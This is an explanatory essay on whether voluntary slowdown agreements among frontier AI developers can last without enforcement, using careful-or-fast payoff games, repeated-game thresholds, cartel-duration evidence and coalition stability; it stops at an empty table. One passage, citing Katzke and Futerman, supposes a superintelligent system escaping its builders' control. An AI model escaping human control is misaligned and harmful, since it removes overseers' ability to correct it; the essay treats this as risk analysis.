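# Voluntary Coordination Among AI Developers: When Game Theory Says It Can Last Without Enforcement

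## What problem does a voluntary agreement have to solve?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models. On 12 September 2026, the heads of four of them (Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind) endorsed a slower pace of development, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). No one could force them to slow down. David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to do so without waiting for the government. Either could have slowed down at any time, but each had reason to worry about what its rivals would do meanwhile. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) listed competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to a coordinated slowdown.

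Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, makes that worry precise. The players here are the developers. A player's payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for that player, counting everything it cares about, from revenue to the risk of catastrophe. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium. An equilibrium would last once the players reached it, but the concept does not predict which equilibrium they will reach, and an equilibrium may be bad for every player.

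Safety adds a further difficulty because a lower risk of disaster is a public good, which everyone enjoys whether or not they helped produce it. A developer that spends six months testing a model bears the whole delay, while its rivals and the general public share in the reduced risk. A rival that does not slow down still benefits, which makes it a free rider. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that competition can push safety spending below the level the companies themselves would prefer. If one company cuts its testing to gain ground, the others cut theirs to catch up, and they finish in much the same order as before with riskier products. Drug companies also want to reach the market early, but they do not cut safety in this way, most plausibly because regulation, liability and customers' demands hold them to a minimum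 standard, which was much lower for AI developers in 2019.

### Voluntary, self-enforcing and enforced agreements

An agreement is voluntary if companies are free to join it, but a voluntary agreement may not last. In a self-enforcing agreement, each party keeps to the terms because doing so is in its own interest, given how the others will respond. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives the example of USB connectors. Manufacturers follow the common standard without any threat of punishment because a connector that departs from it fits few devices.

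External enforcement means penalties from a body outside the agreement, such as a court or a regulator. Schemes that companies join voluntarily are sometimes still backed by a regulator. Askell and colleagues compare two American cases: Responsible Care, a self-regulation programme in the chemical industry, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which nuclear companies inspect one another's plants. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency, can monitor it and impose real sanctions, while Responsible Care has no such arrangement.

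When AI developers promise each other to slow down, no outside party enforces the agreement. It can last only if it is self-enforcing, and whether that is possible depends on the payoffs.

### The careful-or-fast game

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose once between being careful and being fast, without knowing the other's choice. If no disaster happens, they earn 10 each when both are careful and 8 each when both are fast. If only one is fast, it earns 14 and the careful one earns 4. Each fast developer also brings an independent chance p of a disaster that wipes out both payoffs. Two fast developers therefore escape disaster with probability (1 − p)². The expected payoffs are as follows, with A's first in each cell:

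| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 10, 10 | 4(1 − p), 14(1 − p) |
| **A fast** | 14(1 − p), 4(1 − p) | 8(1 − p)², 8(1 − p)² |

If B is careful, A gets 10 from care and 14(1 − p) from speed. Speed wins as long as 14(1 − p) is more than 10, which means as long as p is below 2/7, or about 29%. If B is fast, A gets 4(1 − p) from care and 8(1 − p)² from speed, and speed wins as long as p is below 1/2. B faces the same sums. The type of game therefore changes twice as the risk rises:

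| Chance of disaster p | Both careful | Fast against careful | Careful against fast | Both fast | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 12.6 | 3.6 | 6.48 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.4 | 10 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 2.88 | Stag hunt |
| 0.6 | 10 | 5.6 | 1.6 | 1.28 | Care is best regardless |

When p is below 2/7, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by being fast whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual care to mutual speed. At p = 0.1, the only equilibrium gives each developer 6.48, while mutual care would give each 10. Between 2/7 and 1/2, they are in a stag hunt, where the best response to care is care and the best response to speed is speed, so mutual care and mutual speed are both equilibria. Above 1/2, each developer does best by being careful even if the other is not, so no agreement is necessary.

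The two thresholds differ because a developer whose rival is already racing has less to lose. Racing adds 4 to the developer's payoff in either case, raising it from 10 to 14 if the rival is careful and from 4 to 8 if the rival is racing. But it puts the whole 14 at risk in the first case and only 8 in the second, and the rival's racing may well have destroyed that 8 already.

In these figures, a disaster means that developers lose everything they would have earned and nothing more. If each developer counts a further loss of 26, the thresholds fall from 29% to 10% and from 50% to about 12%. Much of the disagreement about AI races is about how large to make this further loss. Askell and colleagues point out that a company can lose no more than it can pay, so it may give too little weight to the largest disasters. An executive who expects to die in one will weigh it differently. Roussel and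 colleagues, who model races between states, use surveys of AI researchers to put the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%. In the careful-or-fast game, that risk creates a prisoner's dilemma if developers count disaster as zero, but if they count it as minus 26, each does best by being careful whatever others do.

The developers' beliefs about p matter more than its true value, and those beliefs can differ. Suppose A puts the risk at 10% and B puts it at 40%. A will race whatever B does. B would match a careful rival, but it knows that A will race, and at 40% the best response to a racing rival is to race too. One optimist is therefore enough to make both developers race, unless the other thinks the risk is above one half.

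### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Most public discussion assumes the prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the term in July 2026 to a petition by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, who acknowledged that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. That observation fits a stag hunt just as well, because in both games the worst outcome for a developer is being careful while the other races. The games differ in whether a developer would still race if it were sure that its rivals would not.

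The most explicit formal treatment on the prisoner's dilemma side is *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from RAND, an American policy research organisation. It models two countries, such as the United States and China, and assumes that governments steer what their companies do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can stand in for human thinking on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. The countries choose once, simultaneously, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one country is certain to develop AGI, and it receives a payoff of A while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x, which is less than one half. If either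 accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

A country that accelerates while its rival stays at baseline pace therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B), the increase in its chance of winning multiplied by how much more first place is worth than second. If that gain exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, both countries staying at baseline pace is also an equilibrium, and the better of the two. Suppose being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and a country that holds back while the other accelerates has a 20% chance of winning. The gain is then 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, and any shared cost above 2.4 turns the dilemma into what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the structure of a stag hunt. Despite its title, the RAND report establishes only the condition under which the race would be a prisoner's dilemma. Its policy conclusion, that the two countries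 will race as long as both judge the prize to be larger than the danger, is also conditional.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that runs over many rounds, with a chance s in each round that AGI does not yet arrive. Until it does, the countries collect interim returns: C each if both keep to the baseline, and F for a country that accelerates alone. If each country fixes its pace at the outset, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

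((1 − s)/s) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

When s is 0.9, the first fraction is one ninth, so an edge in interim returns can outweigh a temptation almost nine times its size. But the edge has to favour the slower pace, which is doubtful for companies whose customers pay for the most capable model.

Several authors dispute the payoffs that make the race a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), object that the prisoner's dilemma argument for racing overrates the gains and underrates the risks, including the risk that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), start from race advocates' assumption that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything, would give its owner decisive military superiority. They argue that a system that powerful would also threaten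 the state that built it if it escaped control, and would give rivals grounds to attack the project before it was finished. Each state would therefore prefer that nobody built it, and would build it only for fear that the other would. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt.

Their example shows how much the decision then depends on beliefs. The United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of a fatal loss of control. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back, which it considers just as bad as a fatal loss of control. So it builds. If it had put the chance of China building below 10%, it would have held back, even with the same preferences.

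Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, isolates an assumption that matters as much as the size of the risk. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one in turn. Two players each decide whether to start it. Starting brings a player a benefit of 1 and causes an expected damage r to both. If the damages add up, so that two such projects are twice as dangerous as one, the game changes as follows:

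- With r below 1/2, starting is best for each, and both are better off than if neither had started.
- With r between 1/2 and 1, the players are in a prisoner's dilemma.
- With r above 1, each should hold back regardless of the other.

There is no stag hunt at any level of risk. Now suppose the damages do not add up at all, because such systems either always end in catastrophe or never do, and nobody knows which. Once one player has started, the other adds no danger by joining. The game is then a stag hunt whenever r is above 1, no matter how high the risk is, and it is not a prisoner's dilemma at any value of r.

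Conitzer compares this second case to two neighbours who like candles and share a duplex that may be made of extremely flammable material. If it is, one lit candle will burn the whole house down, so a neighbour who sees a candle next door may as well light one too, though neither would light one if they lived alone. Conitzer finds it odd that anyone would end up in the bad equilibrium, where both light candles, and suggests they got there by habit. Both had always lit small candles safely, and each kept expecting the other to light candles after the shops began to sell only large ones.

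He thinks that reality lies somewhere between the two extremes, and the same assumption also affects the other models. In the RAND model, the cost c applies as soon as one country accelerates and does not grow when the other follows, so restraint is never the best reply to a rival that accelerates, however great the danger. Abraham and colleagues list this among their model's limitations. The careful-or-fast game assumes that the risks are independent. If one common flaw decided the outcome for both developers, the game would be a stag hunt at every probability of disaster from 2/7 up to certainty, and there would be no range in which care is best whatever the other developer does.

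Roussel and colleagues get all three regions from one model of two states, where the outcome depends mainly on how bad losing control would be compared with how good a safe victory would be. If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes all and there is little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas make racing the only equilibrium when losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, the game is a stag hunt, and above that both states pause regardless. With unequal states, a fourth pattern can appear, in which the leader pauses for safety and the laggard races to overtake it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) has similar regions of joint pausing and joint racing in a model where two firms adjust their speed continuously.

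There is little to dispute in the models' logic. Whether the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on how they weigh a disaster against winning, and on whether a second racer makes the disaster more likely. Nobody has measured either quantity for AI companies. Most of the models also have states as players, and companies face quite different stakes. A state that loses the race might be subjugated, while a company would lose its market and perhaps go out of business. That makes racing less tempting for a company, but limited liability also gives it less reason to fear a disaster.

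### What each reading asks of an agreement

In a prisoner's dilemma, trust does not help. At p = 0.2, a developer that is certain its rival will take care still earns 11.2 from speed and 10 from care. A promise must therefore be backed by something that changes the payoffs. Either a penalty of more than 1.2 on the fast developer or the prospect of losing more than 1.2 later through the rival's response would be enough.

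In a stag hunt, a promise may be enough, as long as the other side believes it. How confident the other side must be depends on the risk. At p = 0.4, a developer does better by being careful if it thinks there is at least a 23% chance that its rival will be careful too. At p = 0.3, which is barely high enough for the game to be a stag hunt, it needs to be about 85% sure that its rival will be careful.

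Katzke and Futerman conclude from this kind of reasoning that compliance checks can be far from perfect and still suffice. Verification changes beliefs but not payoffs, and the confidence a state needs falls as the gap between the good and bad equilibria widens. They are right that this confidence is always below certainty, but the 85% figure shows that it can still be high. A developer that is unsure whether p is 25% or 35% also does not know whether trust would help it at all.

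Askell and colleagues wrote about companies from the start, and they list what makes cooperation more likely without settling which game is being played. By cooperation they mean an acceptable level of investment in safety; companies that cooperate in this sense go on competing over everything else. A company should cooperate if

t × a + (1 − t) × b > t × c + (1 − t) × d,

where t is the chance it gives to the other's cooperating, a is its payoff when both cooperate, b when it cooperates alone, c when it defects alone and d when both defect. Each term yields one factor:

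- **High trust** (a larger t): the company is more confident that others will do their part.
- **Shared upside** (a larger a): mutual cooperation is worth more.
- **Low exposure** (a larger b): it loses less if others let it down. When the European Union required lead-free solder in electronics, a manufacturer that ignored the rule could not sell there, and so did little harm to those that complied.
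- **Low advantage** (a smaller c): it gains less by letting others down, as with the makers of USB connectors.
- **Shared downside** (a smaller d): mutual defection is worse for everyone. Nuclear companies founded their joint inspection body after the accident at Three Mile Island, which had damaged confidence in all of them.

The five factors do not matter equally in the two games. At p = 0.2 in the careful-or-fast game, mutual care becomes an equilibrium only if its payoff rises from 10 to above 11.2 (shared upside) or the reward for racing alone falls below 10 (low advantage). The other three factors do not affect that comparison. In the stag hunt, all five help. At p = 0.3, for instance, raising the payoff of a careful developer with a fast rival from 2.8 to 3.5 cuts the confidence it needs from 85% to about 68%. Askell and colleagues make the general point that any change which solves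 a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, while the reverse does not hold.

Trust and incentives also reinforce each other. A company that visibly trusts its rivals more gives them reason to trust it, and a visible loss of trust spreads the same way. Companies therefore need to be able to tell what the others are doing. Investment in safety varies by degree, which makes this harder than if each company simply chose to be careful or fast. A company may neglect safety without deciding to, and a vaguely worded agreement leaves the others without a clear threshold for responding.

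Askell and colleagues nonetheless think that games with a single choice tend to be too pessimistic. Real companies make decisions repeatedly, so they can build trust early and have reason to fear retaliation if they betray it. The researchers make an exception for very rapid AI progress, which may in effect give developers only one choice.

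## How can repeated dealings hold an agreement together?

Suppose that A and B play the careful-or-fast game every year instead of once, with p at 0.1. A developer that races this year may then face a racing rival in every later year, which gives it a reason to be careful. This threat is strongest under a strategy called grim trigger, in which a developer is careful until someone races and then races every year after that. No court or regulator has to carry out the punishment, because once a developer expects its rival to race every year, its own best reply is to race too.

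### How much patience does an agreement need?

Let R be a developer's yearly payoff when both are careful, T its payoff from racing against a careful rival, and P its payoff when both race. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a developer gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. A payoff two years away has a weight of δ², and so on. If both play grim trigger, a developer that keeps the agreement can expect

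R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

If it cheats, it gets T once and P in every later year:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Keeping the agreement pays if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

At p = 0.1, T is 12.6, R is 10 and P is 6.48. Cheating gains a developer 2.6 in the first year but loses it 3.52 in each later year, so the threshold for δ is 2.6/6.12, or about 0.425. A developer with a δ of 0.3 values cheating at 15.4 and keeping its word at 14.3, so it cheats. With a δ of 0.9, it values cheating at 71 and keeping its word at 100, so it complies.

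The threshold falls as racing becomes more dangerous. It is 0.67 when racing carries no risk, 0.20 when p is 0.2, and zero when p is 2/7, where the stag hunt begins. Each developer applies the condition with its own δ and its own estimate of p, so one impatient developer can undo an agreement, as can one that is optimistic about the risk.

So far, a disaster has cost the developers one year's payoff, and the game has then carried on. Suppose instead that a disaster ends the game for good. A lone racer then has a 90% chance of reaching the next year, and two racers have an 81% chance. Keeping the agreement is still worth 10/(1 − δ), but cheating is now worth only

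12.6 + 0.9δ × 6.48/(1 − 0.81δ).

The threshold drops to about 0.36. A patient developer, with a δ above about 0.72, would stay careful even if its rival never retaliated, because a 10% chance of losing all its future payoffs outweighs an extra 2.6 today.

### What makes a company patient?

Economists use the same condition to study price-fixing. Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, write the discount factor as e^(−rτ), where r is the interest rate and τ is the time between periods. If the contest may end, this has to be multiplied by s, the chance that there is a next period. A company's δ therefore depends on its impatience, the chance that the contest continues, and the length of a period.

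Impatience alone would rarely bring a healthy company below the threshold. With yearly periods and a contest that is sure to continue, δ falls below 0.425 only if the company demands a return of more than about 135% a year. A company about to run out of money might be that impatient. For a company that discounts at 10% a year, the chance that the contest continues matters much more than impatience. It will keep the agreement as long as it thinks the contest has at least a 47% chance of still running next year.

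A period lasts as long as a company can cheat before the others respond, so faster detection raises δ, just as greater patience does. Suppose the contest has a 70% chance of continuing each year and the company discounts at 10%. If rivals respond after one year, δ is 0.63 and the agreement holds. If they take two years, δ is 0.40 and the agreement fails, even though the company is just as patient.

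The formula also assumes that it does not matter who is ahead when the contest ends. If whoever is ahead at the end wins a large prize, a high chance of the contest ending soon weakens the threat of retaliation and also raises the reward for racing.

### Why does a known last round matter?

Suppose both developers know the game will last exactly ten years. In year ten, neither has any future cooperation to lose, so both race. In year nine, each knows the other will race next year whatever happens now, so restraint earns nothing and both race again. The same reasoning applies to year eight, and so on back to year one, however patient the developers are. The essay *How do we really escape Prisoners' Dilemmas?* extends the argument to games whose length is uncertain but has a known upper limit. If everyone knows the game cannot go beyond year 50, the reasoning starts at year 50 and works back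 in the same way.

If there is always a fair chance of another year, there is no final year from which the unravelling can begin. The developers face the same prospects each year, so the threshold of 0.425 applies throughout. But the chance has to stay high. If the developers expect it to drop to 20% at a known date and stay there, they will both race after that date, and the unravelling will begin from that point.

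A pause that ends on a fixed day therefore has a built-in weakness, unless the companies expect to still need one another's cooperation afterwards. A shared belief that the decisive AI system will arrive by a certain year would create the same weakness. Shared uncertainty about the date makes cooperation easier to sustain, so better forecasts could weaken an agreement.

However, unravelling depends on the game being a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, such as the game at p = 0.4, the developers can be careful even in the last year, so a known end does not unravel the agreement.

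### What does the folk theorem promise?

Grim trigger is one example of a much more general result, the folk theorem, which game theorists knew for years before anyone published it. If a game has no known end and the players are patient enough, almost any average payoffs can arise in equilibrium, as long as the game makes them possible and each player gets more than it could secure against the others' worst treatment. In the careful-or-fast game at p = 0.1, a developer can always secure 6.48 a year by racing. Any of the following could therefore be an equilibrium between patient developers:

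- Both are careful every year, and each averages 10.
- Both are careful every other year and race in between, and each averages 8.24.
- B is always careful and A races one year in four, so that A averages 10.65 and B 8.4.

Permanent racing is also an equilibrium, whatever the value of δ. If each developer expects the other to race every year, neither gains by being careful alone. The theorem shows that cooperation is possible but gives no reason to expect it. For this reason, the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* argues that discounting, an uncertain end and even infinite repetition do not satisfactorily solve the unravelling problem.

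Developers that want to cooperate must therefore agree on which equilibrium to play, and they may prefer different ones. A would prefer the arrangement that lets it race one year in four, and might argue that it deserves this because it has more to lose from a slowdown. B would still do better under those terms than in a permanent race, but it has good reason to hold out for equal ones. Patience does not resolve such disputes, because patient players are also willing to haggle for longer.

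### How forgiving should a developer be?

Grim trigger is a poor strategy for anyone who makes mistakes. Suppose each of two developers has a 5% chance in any year of racing by accident, perhaps because a team skipped a test that its managers thought it had run. The chance that neither slips in ten years is 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36%. In the other 64% of cases, the developers end up racing forever although neither meant to cheat.

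Under tit-for-tat, a less drastic strategy, a player starts by cooperating and then copies whatever the other did in the previous round. In the careful-or-fast game, it deters deliberate cheating at the same threshold as grim trigger, 0.425. But if both developers play it, a single accident starts a feud. If A races by mistake one year, B races the next year while A is careful, then A races while B is careful, and they keep alternating. During the feud, each averages 8.1 a year instead of 10. Another accident may end the feud or leave both racing every year until a further accident. In the long run, they spend half their time in feuds, a quarter in mutual care and a quarter in mutual racing, however rare the accidents are.

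Such feuds also make the threat hard to believe. After A's lapse, B can retaliate and start the alternation, or overlook the lapse and return to earning 10 a year. Any developer with a δ above 0.41 does better by overlooking it, so the patient companies that are best placed to cooperate are also the least likely to carry out tit-for-tat's threat exactly. Grim trigger has a similar problem if the companies can talk. Once both are racing, each earns 3.52 a year less than under mutual care, so both would gain from a fresh start. If they expect from the beginning that they will agree to one, they have less reason to avoid cheating.

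A limited punishment, in which both developers race for a fixed time after any lapse and then return to being careful, avoids most of this. One year of racing is enough to deter cheating if δ is at least 0.74, and two years are enough if it is at least 0.49. Only developers close to the 0.425 threshold need to threaten a permanent race. A developer can also play a version of tit-for-tat that overlooks some lapses at random. If δ is 0.9, it could overlook about half of its rival's lapses without making cheating profitable. It could not overlook them all, because racing every year would then give the rival a payoff of 12.6.

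Mistakes about what a rival has done cause the same trouble as mistakes in one's own conduct. The best-known model of this, by the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter, concerns companies that have agreed to keep prices high but can see only their own sales. Levenstein and Suslow (2006) explain its logic in *What Determines Cartel Success?*. When a company's sales fall, it cannot tell whether a rival has secretly cut its price or customers are simply buying less. If it never reacted, its rivals could cheat freely, so the companies start a price war whenever sales fall far enough. In this model, the threat of a price war keeps every company from cheating, but price wars still break out when demand drops. An AI developer might face a similar puzzle if a rival's new model were suddenly much better, which could mean that the rival had broken the agreement or found a more efficient method.

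### How long do cartels last?

Cartels, in which companies agree to raise prices or restrict output, are a real-world test of these ideas. Each member could earn more for a while by undercutting the others, and no court will make it keep its word. Most cartels are now illegal, but many countries allowed them before the Second World War. Members of international cartels generally assumed that their contracts were legal but that nobody would enforce them. They could meet openly, collect information and penalize one another, but, much like AI developers that promise to slow down together, they could not call on an outside party to enforce the agreement.

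Cartels are only a partial comparison for AI developers. A cartel enriches its members at their customers' expense, while restraint on AI would also benefit people outside the agreement. A cartel member that cheats also does not risk destroying the whole industry. But cartels can show whether rivals are able to hold one another to a promise that no outside authority enforces.

Many cartels have lasted much longer than many economists expected. Following George Stigler's 1964 work on collusion, these economists thought secret price cuts would bring cartels down. In the studies Levenstein and Suslow surveyed in 2006, the average cartel duration ranged from 3.7 to 10 years. The pair later assembled two large samples of their own, one in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* and the other in *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015).

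| Sample | Number | Average duration (years) | Median duration (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case studies from 19 industries | 50 episodes | 14 | 6 |
| International cartels convicted in the US or the EU since 1990 | 81 | 8.1 | 7 |
| Cartels prosecuted in the US, 1961–2013 | 490 with known dates | 6.15 | 5 |

Cartel lifetimes vary widely around these averages. Many cartels collapsed within a year, many others survived for five to ten years, and a few lasted for decades. A cartel in aluminium phosphide, a pesticide, broke up after eleven months because one producer charged far less than the agreed price. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a hundred years before its first breakdown. The oldest of the three samples may overstate how long cartels last, because historians tend to pick industries with a long or colourful record.

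### Why do cartels break up?

Cheating ends agreements less often than Stigler's argument suggests. In the case studies, it ended only three episodes, fewer than one in ten. New competitors ended just over a third, and disputes over terms ended about a quarter. Wars and legal action account for most of the rest. Some older statistical studies attribute 44% or even 59% of breakups to internal conflict, but they count cheating and open disagreement together.

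Among the 81 recent international cartels, Levenstein and Suslow attribute only six breakups mainly to cheating, while almost 80% ended when competition authorities stepped in. This breakdown understates defection, because the authorities offer amnesty to the first member that confesses, which gives a company that wants to leave a cartel good reason to report it. The chemical company Rhône-Poulenc, already under indictment over vitamins, told investigators about its cartel in methionine, a feed additive, but not about another in methylglucamine. The methionine cartel had lost most of its effect on prices because a large producer, Monsanto, refused to join. The methylglucamine cartel was still making money, and its two members controlled the whole world market.

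An agreement can depend heavily on the threat of retaliation. In the bromine industry, Dow Chemical had agreed to leave certain regions to German producers. When war stopped the Germans from exporting, they could no longer punish Dow, and Dow promptly began to sell in those regions.

The evidence on patience is favourable but less consistent. In the international sample, a cartel was more likely to break up if one of its members did not earn enough to cover its interest payments, while general interest rates made no difference. In the larger American sample, Levenstein and Suslow found that high real interest rates went with more breakups and financial distress had no measurable effect. That may be because they had to measure distress for whole industries, since most of the companies were privately held. Both results fit the theory's claim that impatient companies make poor partners, but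 the measure of impatience that predicted breakups in one sample did not do so in the other. The theory also implies that a cartel with more members should be harder to sustain, but the number of members had no detectable effect on how long the international cartels lasted.

Punishment does not work in practice as grim trigger would suggest. Almost all of the 81 cartels relied on the possibility of retaliation, but only 19% are known to have carried it out. That rarity is consistent with the theory, because a threat that works never has to be used. However, the cartels that did retaliate were more likely to collapse. Retaliation may not have caused the collapse, since cartels already in trouble have more to punish. Levenstein and Suslow think that retaliation often reflected a deeper disagreement about how to share the market.

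Members often tolerated small violations. In the American sugar industry of the late 1920s and 1930s, companies accused of cheating could defend themselves before their trade association, the Sugar Institute. The others usually ignored a violation or matched it, and rarely went back to all-out competition. About a third of the international cartels had agreed in advance on how to compensate members that sold less than their share. In the citric acid cartel, a company that exceeded its quota had to buy from one that had fallen short. Cartels with such schemes were significantly less likely to break up. The schemes reduced the gain from cheating and dealt with honest deviations without anyone having to assign blame.

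The same records show the bargaining problem that the folk theorem leaves open. Virtually every cartel in the case studies had disputes over terms, and members often needed several attempts to find an arrangement that worked. Swedish brewers negotiated for a decade with little success before they formed a cartel in 1894, and a further agreement in 1906 lasted fifty years. All 81 international cartels held face-to-face meetings, even when email was available.

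The two-developer game leaves out the danger of new competitors. In the market for vitamin B6, the Chinese share of world sales rose from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and the cartel gave up the following year. Threats among the existing members could not have prevented that, because such threats restrain only those who take part in the repeated dealings.

### What do the detected cartels hide?

Most modern data on cartels come from prosecutors, who find only some of them. Levenstein and Suslow suspect that prosecutors miss many short-lived cartels, which would make cartels look more durable than they are. Other researchers have argued that the data make cartels look less durable than they are, because undetected cartels last longer. Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, show that either bias is possible. If all cartels had the same yearly chances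 of collapse and of discovery, the detected ones would be a representative sample. If some are more fragile than others, the fragile ones tend to collapse before anyone finds them, so the average duration of detected cartels is too high. If some are easier to discover, they are caught early and overrepresented in the sample, so the average is too low.

Harrington and Wei estimate that a cartel has a 17% chance each year of collapsing or being discovered, which corresponds to an average life of about six years. This estimate corrects for an error that is below 20% in most of their simulations but can reach about a third. For a company that discounts at 10% a year, a 17% chance of ending gives a yearly δ of about 0.75, well above the 0.425 needed in the careful-or-fast game.

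The same data cannot separate collapse from discovery, because a yearly figure of 17% could mean that cartels rarely collapse and are often caught, or that they often collapse and are rarely caught. The figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many cartels are never detected. Competition Policy International's *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* reports that most published opinions put the share of cartels that authorities uncover at between 10% and 33%, but durations alone cannot support such an estimate.

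When no prosecutor is pursuing an agreement, the relevant risk is that it will collapse, and for the average cartel that chance is at most 17%. Applying that limit to AI developers would be optimistic. Forty per cent of the international cartels sold chemicals, and chemical products change much more slowly than AI models do. Cartels with a recorded start date had also already reached some agreement. Many attempts to form a cartel failed before that point, and most of those left no record.

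## How many developers must join before restraint pays?

The careful-or-fast game has two players, but the heads of four companies endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, and other companies are only months behind them. Each additional developer is another rival that benefits from the others' restraint and might not join in.

### Restraint in larger groups

Suppose N developers decide every year whether to put one unit of effort into safety, perhaps by delaying a model for further testing. A developer that doesn't contribute keeps the unit, which is worth 1 to it. Each unit contributed is worth *a* to every developer, including the one that contributed it. Economists call this the linear public-goods game. If *a* is below 1, a developer gets back less than it puts in, so in a single year it does best to contribute nothing. If N*a* is above 1, all the developers are better off when everyone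 contributes than when nobody does. When both conditions hold, the game is a prisoner's dilemma with N players.

Each developer gets Na a year if all contribute and 1 if none do. A developer that holds back while the others contribute gets 1 + (N − 1)a. If everyone plays grim trigger, the two-player condition δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) becomes

δ ≥ (1 − a)/((N − 1)a).

The effect of N depends on how a changes as N grows. If more developers divide a fixed amount of risk among them, each one's restraint removes less of it, so a falls. For example, if the total return Na is always 2, then a is 2/N, and the threshold rises with N but never reaches one half.

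| Developers (N) | Return to each per unit (a) | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation | Confidence needed in each rival when δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 19% |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 59% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 76% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 98% |

The threshold stays below one half because a developer that defects gains less than 1 in the first year and loses 1 in every later year, when it gets 1 instead of 2. Cooperation can therefore survive with more players, as long as all of them can see and respond to a single defection.

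If a stays the same as the group grows, cooperation becomes easier. When a is 0.4, the threshold drops from 0.75 for three developers to 0.30 for six, because a developer that cheats loses the contributions of more others. This assumption fits better if each new developer brings a danger of its own. Pecorino (1999), in *The effect of group size on public good provision*, likewise found that the critical discount factor falls towards zero in large groups if the level of provision stays fixed. In a model by Wang and Zudenkova (2014), where members are sometimes unable to contribute, growth helps cooperation in small groups but harms it in large ones.

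The table's last column shows how confident a developer must be that each rival will cooperate, which the threshold for δ leaves out. Suppose each rival either plays grim trigger or never contributes. A single rival that never contributes is enough to end the agreement, so a developer has to trust all of them at once. With two rivals, it should start by contributing if it thinks each is at least 19% likely to cooperate. With nine, that minimum rises to 76%. Martinez Martinez and Normann expect group size to matter for this reason even when the threshold for δ is the same.

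Accidental lapses also become more common as the group grows. If each developer has a 5% chance a year of lapsing by mistake, at least one of three will lapse in 14% of years, and at least one of ten in 40%. Developers that punish a lapse by cutting their own safety effort raise the risk for everyone, including those that did not lapse. They may not even know who lapsed. *Behavioral Mistakes Support Cooperation in an N-Person Repeated Public Goods Game* (2021) studies a game in which players can see how many of their group defected but not which ones.

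### When developers can stay out

Under grim trigger, every developer is assumed to be a party to the agreement. In practice, a developer can decline to join, and the others must then decide whether to go ahead without it. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett studied this problem for treaties between countries, which no third party can enforce. He modelled the number of members, the terms and the conduct of outsiders together.

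An agreement is self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would gain by joining (external stability). Economists first devised these two tests for price cartels. Barrett (1995) works through a simple case that fits developers as well as countries in *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the United Nations' food agency, the FAO.

Let each of N identical developers choose how much effort q to put into safety. Every unit of effort is worth 1 to each developer, so the benefits are linear. The cost of effort is q²/2, which means that each further unit costs more than the one before. A developer on its own stops at q = 1, where another unit would cost more than the 1 it brings in. Members of an agreement choose the effort that is best for them jointly. With k members, a unit of effort is worth k to the group, so each member chooses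 q = k. Total effort is then k² from the members and N − k from the outsiders, and the payoffs are

member: N − k + k²/2

outsider: N − k + k² − 1/2.

If a member leaves, it becomes an outsider to an agreement of k − 1. Putting k − 1 into the outsider's payoff gives N + k² − 3k + 3/2. Staying is at least as good if

N − k + k²/2 ≥ N + k² − 3k + 3/2,

which simplifies to k² − 4k + 3 ≤ 0, or (k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0. The condition holds only for k between 1 and 3, however many developers there are. The comparison that a member faces shows why:

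| Members before one leaves | Cost the leaver saves | Benefit it loses |
|---|---|---|
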